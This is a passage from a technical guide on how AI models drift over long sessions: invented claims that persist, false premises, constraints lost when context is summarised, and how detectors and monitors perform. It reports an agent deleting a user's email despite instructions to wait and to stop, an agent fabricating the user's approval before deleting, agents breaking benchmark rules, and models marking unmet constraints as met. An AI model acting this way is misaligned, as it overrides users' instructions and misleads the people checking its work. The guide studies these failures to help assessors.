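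Making the bracketed note longer did not help either model. Putting the hedge in a full sentence instead of a short phrase raised survival by 12.5 points for Haiku but only 0.6 for Sonnet, so the best wording seems to depend on the model. Labels also worked less well when sources disagreed. In one example, the sales team said Helsinki and the account plan listed Berlin, and a single "source" field has no natural place for both.

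These limits are much tighter than most notes would need, and the advantage was small with looser limits. Still, Haiku lost about 70% of the labelled hedges, so labels can't replace a record kept outside the model.

### Measuring how far a guess spreads

A trace follows one claim at a time. To describe a whole session, an assessor can count the unsupported claims the model makes and record what it does with them. *MedBench v5* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for medical models, defines measures for this that work for other subjects too.

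Suppose the user asks at turn 58 whether the events had enough helpers, and the model concludes that they did. Its replies on this subject contain five numbers and eight other factual claims. The model invented the claims that there were 40 volunteers, that they were trained and that most of them were students. It later repeated the first two claims, but not the one about students.

After the model first invented a claim, it had four chances to use an invented claim as a premise. It did so twice, in the ratio at turn 47 and in the conclusion at turn 58, where it cited four pieces of evidence, including the number of volunteers and their training.

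| Measure | What it divides | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical fabrication | Invented numbers by all numbers | 1 / 5 | 20% |
| Unsubstantiated facts | Other unsupported claims by all other factual claims | 2 / 8 | 25% |
| Persistence | Invented claims that reappear by all invented claims | 2 / 3 | 67% |
| Cross-contamination | Uses as a premise by opportunities for such use | 2 / 4 | 50% |
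| Dependency of the conclusion | Unsupported evidence by all evidence in the conclusion | 2 / 4 | 50% |

Only 3 of the 13 claims are unsupported, but they make up half the evidence for the conclusion. Even when a model rarely invents claims, its final text can be unreliable if it keeps reusing the same few guesses.

The cross-contamination figure is the hardest to reproduce, because two assessors may disagree about what counts as an opportunity. None of the measures accounts for hedging. "Perhaps 40" and "40" both count as unsupported, so the assessor still needs the hedge column in the trace.

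Ding, Jiang and colleagues turned 90 medical cases into 720 conversations by withholding evidence, delaying it, adding a contradiction, or combining these changes. They tested leading models, including Claude Opus 4.7. The changes had little effect on how often models introduced unsupported claims, but they made models repeat such claims and reason from them more often. Combining missing and delayed evidence had the worst effect. An explicit contradiction sometimes made models more cautious but did not reliably stop a false claim from spreading.

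A judge model identified the unsupported claims and their reuse, and the paper reports no human check of those judgements. When people rated other answers from the benchmark, their agreement with the automatic scores was only fair (a weighted kappa of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). The general pattern is plausible, but small differences between models are probably not meaningful.

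### False premises in conversations about images

*MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models resist a false premise once later questions build on it. It ran 2,000 six-turn conversations about images with each of 11 models. The simulated user asks about the image in the first two turns, then assumes something false at turn 3, for instance by asking why an animal that isn't there is running. At turn 4 the user refers to the false premise with a word like "it", and at turn 5 asks the model to draw a conclusion from it. At turn 6 the user tells the model to look closely at the image again. The table gives the share of correct answers for five of the models.

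| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 35% | 51% | 24% | 11% | 74% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56% | 37% | 43% | 25% | 18% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 39% | 47% | 52% | 49% | 78% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65% | 37% | 61% | 59% | 65% | 76% |
| Seed-1.6 | 66% | 38% | 69% | 64% | 63% | 78% |

Gemini rejected the false premise about half the time at turn 3, but by turn 5 it answered only one question in nine correctly. Kimi K2.5 and Seed-1.6 held up much better. A model that challenges a false premise when it first appears may therefore accept it two turns later, when a question is based on it.

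Jiang and colleagues attribute the falls to the growing influence of the conversation relative to the image. But each turn asks a different kind of question, so some of the falls may come from differences in difficulty. This is especially likely at turn 2, which asks about finer details and locations. Every model did much worse on that turn, even though the main false premise had not yet appeared.

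The evidence that errors carry over within a conversation is somewhat better. GPT-5 answered all of turns 3 to 5 correctly in 23% of conversations. If its errors at those turns were independent, it would have done so in about 12% ($0.467 \times 0.519 \times 0.494$). Its errors therefore tend to occur in the same conversations, which could be because one error leads to another or because some images are harder than others.

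The simulated user introduces the premise, so the test doesn't measure how often models build on their own guesses. It more closely resembles turn 52 of the grant session, where the user repeats the figure of 40 and the model accepts it. Giving the image more weight while the model writes barely reduced the errors, raising Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy at turn 5 from 3.2% to 3.5%.

Nearly every model made a large recovery after a plain request to look again. The image was still available, so the model could check its answer against something other than the conversation. In the grant session, a similar request could work for the venue, because the correction at turn 20 is still available. For the number of volunteers, the model would find only its own guess and later copies of it, so the user has to get the number from another source.

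## Checking what survives when a session is summarised

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an AI agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model operate a user's accounts. Willison (2026) quotes her request, which ended with "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting email anyway. It continued while she messaged it to stop, and she had to run to her computer to stop the deletions.

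Yue says compaction lost the instruction. The same request had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger a summary. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports this as her account. She wasn't certain it was the whole cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find and might have missed one. According to Gizmodo's *Meta Exec Learns the Hard Way*, the agent later wrote that it remembered the order and had "violated" it. That is weak evidence against her explanation, since the agent may have learned of the order from her later messages. But a lost instruction doesn't explain why the agent ignored "Stop don't do anything", which she sent while it was deleting emails.

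### How compaction works

Software compacts a session when its length reaches a set number of tokens. In coding tools, the limit is usually 90% to 95% of the context window, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). Some developers set it much lower because models do worse with long inputs. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites advice from Anthropic to compact at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work.

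The software then asks a model, usually the one doing the work, to summarise the session. It puts the summary into a fresh context and tells the model to continue. As *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains, whatever the summary leaves out no longer reaches the model. The user may still see the whole conversation on screen, which makes the loss easy to overlook.

Some programs keep a little of the original text as well. In the notation of Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, $P$ is a fixed prompt that always stays, $H_t$ is the history since the last summary, and $R_t$ is the latest exchange, which the software keeps word for word. The new summary is

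$$M_t = C(P, M_{t-1}, H_t, R_t),$$

where $C$ is the model that writes it, and work continues from $P$, $M_t$ and $R_t$. The second summary therefore draws on the first one, not on the text that the first one replaced. If an instruction is missing from $M_1$ and isn't in $P$, it comes back only if someone states it again.

### Comparing the summary with the record

The assessor should compare the summary with the reference record before any more work is done. Suppose that at turn 24 of the grant session the user writes, "Don't change the budget table without asking me", and that the software compacts the session after turn 30 and produces this:

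> The user is writing a grant report on a project led by Marta Kowalczyk. The project had 312 participants and 40 volunteers, and its showcase took place in York. Budget amounts are in euros. The introduction and the showcase paragraph are finished. The next steps are to write the closing summary and send the report to the funder.

| Item in the record | In the summary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marta Kowalczyk (turn 1) | Same | Kept |
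| 312 participants (turn 1) | Same | Kept |
| All amounts in euros (turn 1) | "Budget amounts are in euros" | Altered |
| "perhaps 40" volunteers (turn 15) | "40 volunteers" | Altered |
| York (turn 20) | Same | Kept |
| Ask before changing the budget table (turn 24) | Nothing | Missing |
| No entry | "send the report to the funder" | No source |

The altered items are the easiest to miss, because a search for "euros" or "40" still finds them. The lost hedge is a case of hardening. The euro rule has become narrower, and a model could now reasonably use pounds outside the budget. *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a request to "use type hints everywhere" became a preference for a consistent style with type hints. In a case from *Slipstream*, an instruction to remove a function's calls from one file but keep them in another became an instruction to remove them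 everywhere.

If the software hides the summary, the assessor can copy the session and ask the model in that copy to list the instructions and facts that currently apply. Whether or not the summary is visible, the assessor can correct a missing or altered item by pasting its row from the record into the next message.

### Entries that nobody asked for

The last row of the table comes from checking the summary back against the session. Such entries are common partly because developers ask for them. Min and Chen collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that developers ask for decisions or next steps in 21 of them, so the model that writes the summary also has to plan.

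They then examined 667 summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote with OpenClaw's prompt while working in simulated apps. A judge model checked whether each summary entry had a source in the apps' output or the previous summary.

| Part of the summary | Entries | No source found |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 2,600 | 67.7% |
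| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |

The last two figures overstate the problem, because Min and Chen did not count the user's task as a source, even though it stayed in the model's input word for word. An entry that correctly repeated the user's request could therefore count as unsupported. Min and Chen describe all these shares as upper bounds.

Even so, in 29 of 35 failed runs, the agent failed by acting on a specific entry in the summary, and 25 of those 29 entries had no support in the apps' output or contradicted it. In one run, the user wanted to send a friend the movie titles the friend had asked for. The summary reduced this to sending the movie list, and the agent sent every title. Removing unsupported entries raised the share of tasks solved in all three attempts by 2.1% to 8.9%, depending on the model and the test.

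Each summary contained about four unsupported decisions or to-dos, but only a fifth of them reappeared in the next summary. The model mostly invented new ones each time, so the assessor has to check every new summary. In a drafting session, the user's messages must count as sources, or the check would reject the euro rule along with the invented items.

### Testing behaviour afterwards

An instruction can survive in the summary and still have no effect. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated Yue's case with an inbox of 460 messages and an agent running on gpt-oss-120b. The user asked for suggestions about what to delete and added "don't act until I tell you to". The scripted follow-ups, such as "Keep going.", contained no permission to delete anything. The software compacted each session once, at 100,000 tokens.

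| Stage | Sessions with a deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the instruction restated | 13 of 100 |

The instruction survived summarisation in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted email in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 that had lost the instruction (37%). These rates are rough because the researchers continued each of 20 summaries five times, and only five of those summaries had kept the instruction.

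The agent did not always delete emails after losing the instruction, and it sometimes deleted them even when the instruction had been restated. In one failure, it wrote something resembling the user's approval and acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete function at the same time, eventually deleting eight emails.

In a behavioural test, the assessor copies the session and gives the model a task that a rule should affect. In the grant session, the assessor could write, "Make all the tables match in style." A model that still follows the turn-24 rule will ask before it touches the budget table. Asking for a sentence on the cost of venue hire tests the euro rule. If the model fails, the assessor can repeat the request with the rule pasted in to see whether the summary caused the failure or the model wouldn't have followed the rule anyway.

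How software presents a summary may matter too. Min and Chen report that an agent called Hermes puts a notice before each summary telling the model to treat it as background, not as active instructions. This helps stop the model from acting on tasks invented in the summary, but it could also make the model less likely to follow a genuine rule that now exists only there.

Testing soon after compaction will find many of the errors. *Slipstream* compared what an agent did after compaction with what it would have done with the full history. In web searches, 97% of errors first appeared in the agent's next step. In coding, 60% did, and 88% appeared within three steps. The tests used two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Seed-OSS-36B, and measured errors that affected the current task. The loss of a rule about the budget table, however, could go unnoticed until someone mentions a table.

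### How many constraints survive

The inbox instruction is what Wang and colleagues call a side constraint, a user's instruction about how to do a task rather than the task itself. Their benchmark, CONPACT, has 15 of these, such as "Don't write my phone number into any file" and a rule to give measurements in metric units. The researchers added each one to the first user message of 50 long sessions in each of three settings (chat, work with tools, and online research), which gives 750 cases per setting. A model then summarised each session, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the constraint was still in the summary. In a check of 50 summaries, GPT-5.4 agreed with a human on all of them.

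The table shows the share of constraints that survived. The Pi prompt, which OpenClaw uses, has a heading for constraints and preferences, but Anthropic's prompt does not.

| Summary written by | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
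| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |
| Separate list kept by Qwen3.5-9B | 93.7% | 95.1% | 90.3% |

Excluding the separate list, the average is 17%, but the results vary hugely. That average includes two methods that write no summary, one of which keeps only the last five turns, and these saved almost nothing. Without them, the average is about 23%. The GPT-5.4-mini tests used fewer cases and longer sessions, with 220,000 tokens compared with 100,000 for the other models.

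The chat sessions are also artificial. Each one joins an average of 128 separate conversations, so the constraint is one remark among many unrelated requests. A real drafting session is much more coherent. But at most 28.6% of the constraints that people had written in real software requests survived in any test.

Constraints survived more often when they came later in a session and when the session was shorter. With gpt-oss-120b and the Pi prompt, 36% of constraints survived in the tool sessions when they came in the first message, 57% when they came in the middle and 80% when they came in the last message before compaction. In some tests with sessions of 10,000 tokens, around 90% survived. Summaries of longer sessions were hardly any longer, so they had less room for each item. The user gave the euro rule at turn 1, the position where constraints survived least often.

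### Keeping constraints in a separate list

The last row of the table comes from a program that records constraints separately from the summary. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives and adds any lasting constraint to a list, which the software attaches to the summary after compaction. To see whether the list changed behaviour, Wang and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120b to choose between a reply that obeyed the constraint and one that broke it. Average compliance rose from about 54% with the summary alone to between 93% and 96% with the list.

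Guessing would give 50% on such a test, so the researchers also calculate how much of the possible gain a summary preserves. If $c_{\text{none}}$ is compliance when the model has the full history without the constraint, $c_{\text{sum}}$ is compliance with the summary, and $c_{\text{restated}}$ is compliance with the summary plus the constraint restated, effective retention is

$$\frac{c_{\text{sum}} - c_{\text{none}}}{c_{\text{restated}} - c_{\text{none}}}.$$

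For gpt-oss-120b with Anthropic's prompt in the tool sessions, this is $(58.5 - 46.1)/(98.3 - 46.1)$, or about 24%. With the full history, including the constraint, compliance was only 65.1%. A short summary with the rule restated worked much better than the complete session, so restating the rules is worthwhile even when the model still has the full history.

The program does only part of what a reference record does, so it can't replace one. Its instructions exclude background facts and one-off corrections, so it would not keep the 312 participants or the change from Leeds to York. As described, it only adds to the list, so a rule that the user later withdraws would presumably stay on it.

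A simpler remedy, adding a sentence to Anthropic's prompt that asks for every lasting constraint, helps less. In the chat sessions, this raised survival from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B.

### Losses over repeated summaries

Long tasks can involve ten or more compactions. Salle and colleagues tracked three rules through such tasks in ProgramBench, where an agent must rebuild a program without seeing its source code. The rules forbid copying the original program, forbid internet access and require an original implementation. The rules appear once, in the first message, and the compaction prompt includes a request for constraints that should persist.

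The first summary was missing about one of the three rules, and the tenth about two. The last column of the table shows what would happen if each summary lost a third of the remaining rules, independently of earlier summaries.

| Summary | Rules missing, measured | Rules missing, independent loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 10th | 1.93 | 2.95 |
| 15th | 2.41 | 2.99 |
| 30th | 2.65 | 3.00 |

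Under independent loss, only $3 \times (2/3)^{10} \approx 0.05$ rules would remain after ten summaries. In fact about one did.

One possible reason is that some rules are much more likely to survive than others. If half of them had a 95% chance of surviving each summary and the other half had a 40% chance, about two thirds would survive the first summary and 30% would survive ten, close to the measured 36%. A rule may also be easier to keep once a model has written it into a summary, because it then appears in a short text instead of a long history.

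Some of the rise from one missing rule to two may reflect differences between the models that wrote the earlier and later summaries, not further loss within a run. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked an average of 0.51 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Opus also compacted less often, so the later summaries probably come mostly from the GPT models. The first summary deserves an assessor's closest check. A rule that survives it is less likely than average to be lost later, but it can still be lost.

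Agents that broke the rules had started before the first compaction, so the missing rules did not explain cheating in these runs. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent already breaking a rule may have less reason to write it down.

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, found a smaller initial loss. They placed 20 project decisions, such as a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three, in a short conversation of 88 turns and 23,000 characters. The first summary shortened the conversation only ninefold and left 91% of the decisions intact. The second lost about a third of those, leaving 62%, and the third lost about a quarter of what remained, leaving 46%.

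### Exact facts

Zahn and Chana also had Claude compress 2,000 invented drug measurements from 111,000 characters to about 3,000. They then asked it about 20 of the measurements. Claude answered eight correctly and said it lacked the information for the other 12.

The 40% success rate is hard to accept as an estimate for all 2,000 facts. With only 20 questions, the true rate could be from about 22% to 61%. Even 22% would mean fitting about 440 measurements into 3,000 characters, or about seven characters each. A second test, on four models, gave much lower figures.

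| Model | Not compressed | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 95% | 80% | 45% | 15% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 10% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 5% |

The test is extreme because a summary can safely leave out almost nothing from a list of unrelated measurements. A grant report has far fewer figures, and a summary could include them all. But a 60-line budget is closer to the drug data, so the assessor should expect the model to need the file itself.

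Whether Claude disclosed that information had been lost in the summary depended on what it was asked. It said so immediately when someone asked for a specific measurement that was missing. But nobody asked about the missing project decisions, so Claude followed ordinary defaults without mentioning that the decisions were gone.

### Why the studies disagree about harm

Compaction can remove rules and facts without affecting scores on a task. Salle and colleagues made agents compact their context when it reached a set limit, which ranged from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens, and GPT-5.4 did not get worse even with 16 or more compactions. But on tasks that involved reproducing research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a 400,000-token window, scored about 0.60 with a limit of 260,000 tokens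 or more and 0.38 with the lowest limit.

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much greater harm. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts and stopped the agent a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. One of 12 models then summarised the history in about a tenth of its length, and the same agent tried to finish the task from the summary. It succeeded in 56.7% of attempts on average, ranging from 46.0% with summaries by Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro to 68.5% with those by Claude Opus 5. The agent could take no more steps than the original successful run had needed. It might sometimes have run out of steps even with the full history, so summarising may not account for the whole drop from 100%.

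The results for different kinds of work help to reconcile the two studies.

| Point of compaction | Web search, with summary | Coding, with summary | Coding, files only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% |
| Halfway | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| Three quarters | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% |

In coding, the agent's progress is in the files, which it can read again. Late in a task, it did fairly well using the files without a summary or history. In web search, the evidence exists only in the session, and a later compaction can lose more of it. Most of the tasks Salle and colleagues used resemble the coding case.

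Like the search evidence, the constraints a user states in conversation aren't stored in any file. In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them, far more than in CONPACT, probably because the sessions were coherent and many of the constraints described the product. Summaries dropped only 6.2% of descriptions of what to build, but 35.9% of instructions on how to work and 36.8% of limits on what to touch. CompAct-Bench can't measure this kind of loss for its task instructions, because the software kept those word for word.

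In the grant session, the model can reread the current draft if it is in a file, so it will probably recover the surname and the venue. But the draft doesn't include the request to ask before changing the budget table. Saving the full history to a file is not enough. When Salle and colleagues tried this, no model did better, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. It is safer to paste the rows that still apply into the first message after each compaction, so that the model receives them whether or not it searches the file.

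## How well automatic detection works

Checking every name, rule and hedge by hand is slow, but software can do part of it. Detectors differ mainly in the evidence they use.

| Detector | What it needs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that match text against the reference record | A complete record and a list of allowed variants | Anything not in the record, and lost hedges |
| Judge models | The record or the earlier text, and a clear question | Small changes in text that otherwise looks right |
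| Signals from inside the model | Access to token probabilities or internal activations | Errors the model makes confidently |
| Statistics of the conversation | A long log of messages | Changes to single facts |

In the grant session, a rule would flag "Kowalska" and "321" but pass "40 trained volunteers".

Three numbers describe a detector's accuracy:

- *Recall* is the share of real errors that it catches.
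- *Precision* is the share of its alarms that are real errors.
- *The false-alarm rate* is the share of correct items that it flags.

### Overall ratings by a judge model

The programs that scored DELEGATE-52 are detectors of the first type, with the original document as the record. Writing one for each of 52 fields took a lot of work, so Laban and colleagues tested whether eight general-purpose measures could replace them. Two of the measures were judge models, GPT 5.4 and GPT 5 Nano, which rated from 0 to 100 how well a document's meaning was preserved. The others compared wording or used smaller models to compare meaning.

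The test used 9,851 results, spread evenly over fields and score levels. Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$ measured agreement with the field-specific scores. It is 1 when two measures rank the documents in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. GPT 5.4 had the highest correlation, 0.634, but ROUGE-L, a simple and free measure of shared word sequences, reached 0.624.

Many of these results were easy to score because half the document was missing. In about 4,600 harder cases, where the length had changed by no more than 20%, GPT 5.4's correlation with the field-specific scores fell to 0.474. The square of that is 0.22, which is the basis for the paper's statement that general measures capture at most 25% of the variance in the field-specific scores. The same calculation on the full sample gives 40%. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.474 means that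 the judge puts two documents in the right order about two times in three, compared with one in two by guessing.

The judges tended to overrate damaged documents, which still looked much like the originals. Measures of wording penalised harmless rephrasing. GPT 5.4 also cost between $4 and $5 per 1,000 judgements, which would have roughly doubled the cost of the experiment.

This test covers overall ratings. Judging whether a draft agrees with a single row of the record is easier. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) gives another reason to check items separately, although it studies changes between versions of a model, such as a greater readiness to resist oversight, rather than changes within a session. The researchers deliberately induced such changes and found them concentrated in a few dimensions, so a single overall score would have missed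 them.

### How the ConStory checker works

ConStory-Bench's checker gives its judge model, o4-mini, narrower questions. It works in four stages:

1. *Extract.* A separate prompt for each of the five error categories collects passages that might conflict with others, such as every mention of a quantity.
2. *Pair.* The model compares the passages two at a time and labels each pair consistent or contradictory.
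3. *Quote evidence.* For each contradiction, it records both quotations, their positions, the reasoning and the type of error.
4. *Report.* The results go into a structured file that gives the exact position of every quotation.

In the grant report, the first stage would collect "312 participants" from the introduction and "321 participants" from the summary, and the second would label them contradictory. The quotations let a person confirm the error in seconds. But if the report used 321 throughout, the checker would find no contradiction.

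To measure its accuracy, Li and colleagues had a Qwen3 model write 200 stories with 1,000 deliberate errors, 200 in each category.

| Category | Reports | Correct reports | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 126 | 121 | 60.5% | 96.0% |
| Facts and details | 148 | 125 | 62.5% | 84.5% |
| Narration and style | 76 | 70 | 35.0% | 92.1% |
| Timeline and plot | 147 | 120 | 60.0% | 81.6% |
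| World and setting | 125 | 114 | 57.0% | 91.2% |
| All | 622 | 550 | 55.0% | 88.4% |

The checker found just over half the errors, so a clean report is weak evidence that a text is consistent. It missed three in eight errors in the "facts and details" category, which includes names and quantities.

Two professional web-novel writers did far worse, catching 14% of the errors according to the paper's table and 17% according to its text. But they got through all 200 stories in two days, at a dollar per story. Even with ten-hour days, that is six minutes per story, so their result is weak evidence of how well a careful reader with a reference record would do.

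The precision figure is also hard to apply elsewhere. In this test, 72 of the checker's reports matched no planted error, or 0.36 per story. In the main benchmark, the checker reported 0.09 errors per story for GPT-5, so its false alarm rate must be lower on those stories. Some of the 72 may have been real errors that the Qwen3 model made by accident.

### Detectors built for conversations

A detector for a session needs the user's earlier messages as well as the source documents. *HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for a chatbot on Indian consumer law. It looks for hallucinations, which are statements the source material doesn't support. A model summarises the conversation so far, retrieves legal documents and lists suspect statements. It then rates each statement's severity from 1 to 5 and discards those rated below 4.

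The team tested the detector on 115 conversations averaging about seven turns, alongside two existing detectors that look at one reply at a time.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM 2.1 | 27.9% | 98.4% |
| LettuceDetect | 30.6% | 96.9% |
| HalluDetect with Llama 3.1 8B | 54.6% | 80.6% |
| HalluDetect with GPT-4o mini | 54.3% | 94.3% |

The single-reply detectors caught nearly every error partly because they flagged so much, including polite offers of help and questions to the user. HalluDetect's severity rating removes many of these false alarms, but almost half of its remaining alarms were still false. The recall figures may be somewhat too high, because the annotators looked for missed errors while reviewing the detector's output.

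Fidelity checks can wrongly flag details that the user supplied. HalluDetect flagged an email address in a draft letter because it appeared in no legal document, although the user had given it earlier in the chat. A detector that made the same mistake in the grant session would flag Marta Kowalczyk's name.

Both models used in HalluDetect are old, and there is little evidence on how well detectors work on 2026 models. *HalluHard* (2026) shows that newer models still hallucinate often. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in more than 30% of cases across 950 conversations on law, research, medicine and coding, even with web search. The benchmark does not test how well detectors find these errors.

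### Entropy and hidden states

A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and those probabilities may show that it was unsure even when the wording doesn't. If the $K$ most likely tokens have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$, the entropy at that point is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

and the entropy of a passage is the average over its tokens. Suppose the model is about to name the showcase venue. If it gives York 90% and Leeds 10%, the entropy is 0.47. At 50% each it is 1, and if York is certain it is 0.

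Li and colleagues found that average entropy was higher in passages containing errors than in the stories as a whole. It was 1.28 compared with 1.07 for Qwen3-4B, or 19% higher, and 1.28 compared with 1.14 for Qwen3-30B, or 12% higher. They suggest using high entropy to trigger a check.

Using a model's uncertainty to detect errors would need more evidence. The passages with errors are full of names, dates and quantities, which are probably harder to predict than the surrounding words even when correct, so a fairer test would compare them with correct passages of the same kind. The researchers also don't report how many errors a given threshold would catch, or how many correct passages it would flag. Nam and colleagues found that repetition can remove a model's uncertainty, so a mistake that has appeared in ten drafts may no longer look uncertain.

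Hidden states, the numbers a model computes as it reads and writes, carry more information than the final probabilities. A common way to use them is to train a probe, a simple statistical model that makes predictions from these numbers. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025), He, Ramachandran and colleagues trained probes to predict whether Gemma 3 4B would change its answer to a maths question on the next turn. The model changed its answer in half the test cases, so guessing would score 0.50. When the user's message was "Think again", the probe's score rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.89 by layer 3. When the message was "You are wrong", the score never exceeded 0.58.

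The probe therefore worked least well under the kind of pressure most likely to make a model drop a right answer. It also predicts changes rather than errors, and a change may be an improvement. The test covered one small model, and the results have no error bars.

### Instability under follow-up questions

Another approach is to question the model further and see whether its answers hold. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, continue the conversation after an answer until there are 20 replies in all. A classifier trained on hidden states gives each reply $k$ a score $S_k$ between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be a hallucination. SpikeScore is the sharpest bend in that series:

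$$\text{SpikeScore} = \max_k\, |S_{k+1} - 2S_k + S_{k-1}|.$$

The measure is 0 when scores climb steadily through 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and 1.0 when they jump from 0.3 to 0.8 and back to 0.3. It is based on the idea that a model defending a wrong answer tends to contradict itself and then reverse again.

The researchers trained the classifier on one set of questions and tested it on five other sets. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

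| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model how confident it is | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| The classifier on the first answer only | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| ICR Probe, the best rival | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| SpikeScore | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Tracking the classifier's scores over 20 replies clearly works better than using its verdict on a single reply, but an AUROC of 0.79 is still modest. If the scores follow bell curves and the threshold allows 5% false alarms, the detector would catch roughly 30% to 60% of wrong answers, depending on how much more the scores of wrong answers vary than those of right answers.

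SpikeScore also tests truth rather than fidelity. It might help with the 40 volunteers, since an unsupported figure could well prove unstable under questioning, but nobody has tested it on guesses that came to be stated as fact during a session. Each check takes 19 further replies, so it suits a few important claims better than every sentence in a report.

### Confidence signals that disagree

Tran measured four of these signals on the same conversations and found that they often moved in different directions, which suggests that they don't all measure one underlying confidence. The table shows the AUROC of each signal in separating Qwen2.5-7B's right answers from its wrong ones on 195 trivia questions, before and after a user pushed a wrong answer.

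| Signal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence the model states in words | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Likelihood of the answer's tokens | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Hidden-state probe trained on first answers | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Probability of "true" when the model judges its answer | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Before the push, three of the signals were about equally good. Afterwards, the likelihood and the probe had lost most of their value.

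Asking the model to answer again also moved the signals in different directions. Accuracy barely changed, but stated confidence fell by 0.10 while the likelihood rose by 0.14 and the probe's score by 0.15. On answers that were wrong both times, the probe's score rose by 0.38. The probe seemed to track whichever answer the model was keeping, so a monitor based on it would have indicated more confidence as an error persisted.

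Only Qwen2.5-7B showed this exact pattern. Four other models showed different patterns, but their signals also disagreed. A threshold set on first answers may therefore fail later in a session, and a threshold for one signal can't be used to infer a threshold for another.

### Asking the model directly

Asking the model itself needs the fewest resources of any detection method, and how well it works depends heavily on the question. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) had four open models of 7 to 15 billion parameters state their confidence at each step of a maths problem. Their average confidence was still 95.1% to 99.9% at the step where they made their first error. Confidence fell by ten points or more on fewer than 9% of errors for Llama 3.1 8B and fewer than 1.6% for the other three. The models could often recover when Theron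 inserted an expression of doubt, so the problem was that they didn't notice the error.

A separate check on a finished reply can do much better. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) studies cases where a message conflicts with a higher-priority instruction. The tested model often broke the instruction, but in a separate check it recognised both the conflict and its own faulty reply almost perfectly. The researchers used this ability to build two monitors. One reads the conversation in parallel and restarts the reply with a warning if it finds a conflict. The other reads the draft and rewrites it if it breaks a rule, which is slower but also catches cases where the model understood the rule and still failed to follow it. Both substantially reduced rule violations in long inputs.

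The models in Kruthof's study marked constraints as met when their own drafts had broken them, but they filled in the checklist along with the draft. It is safer to check the draft in a new chat that contains only the draft, one row of the record, and a specific question such as "Is every amount in this text in euros?" A general question about whether the session has drifted gives the model nothing to compare the draft against.

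### Structural coherence

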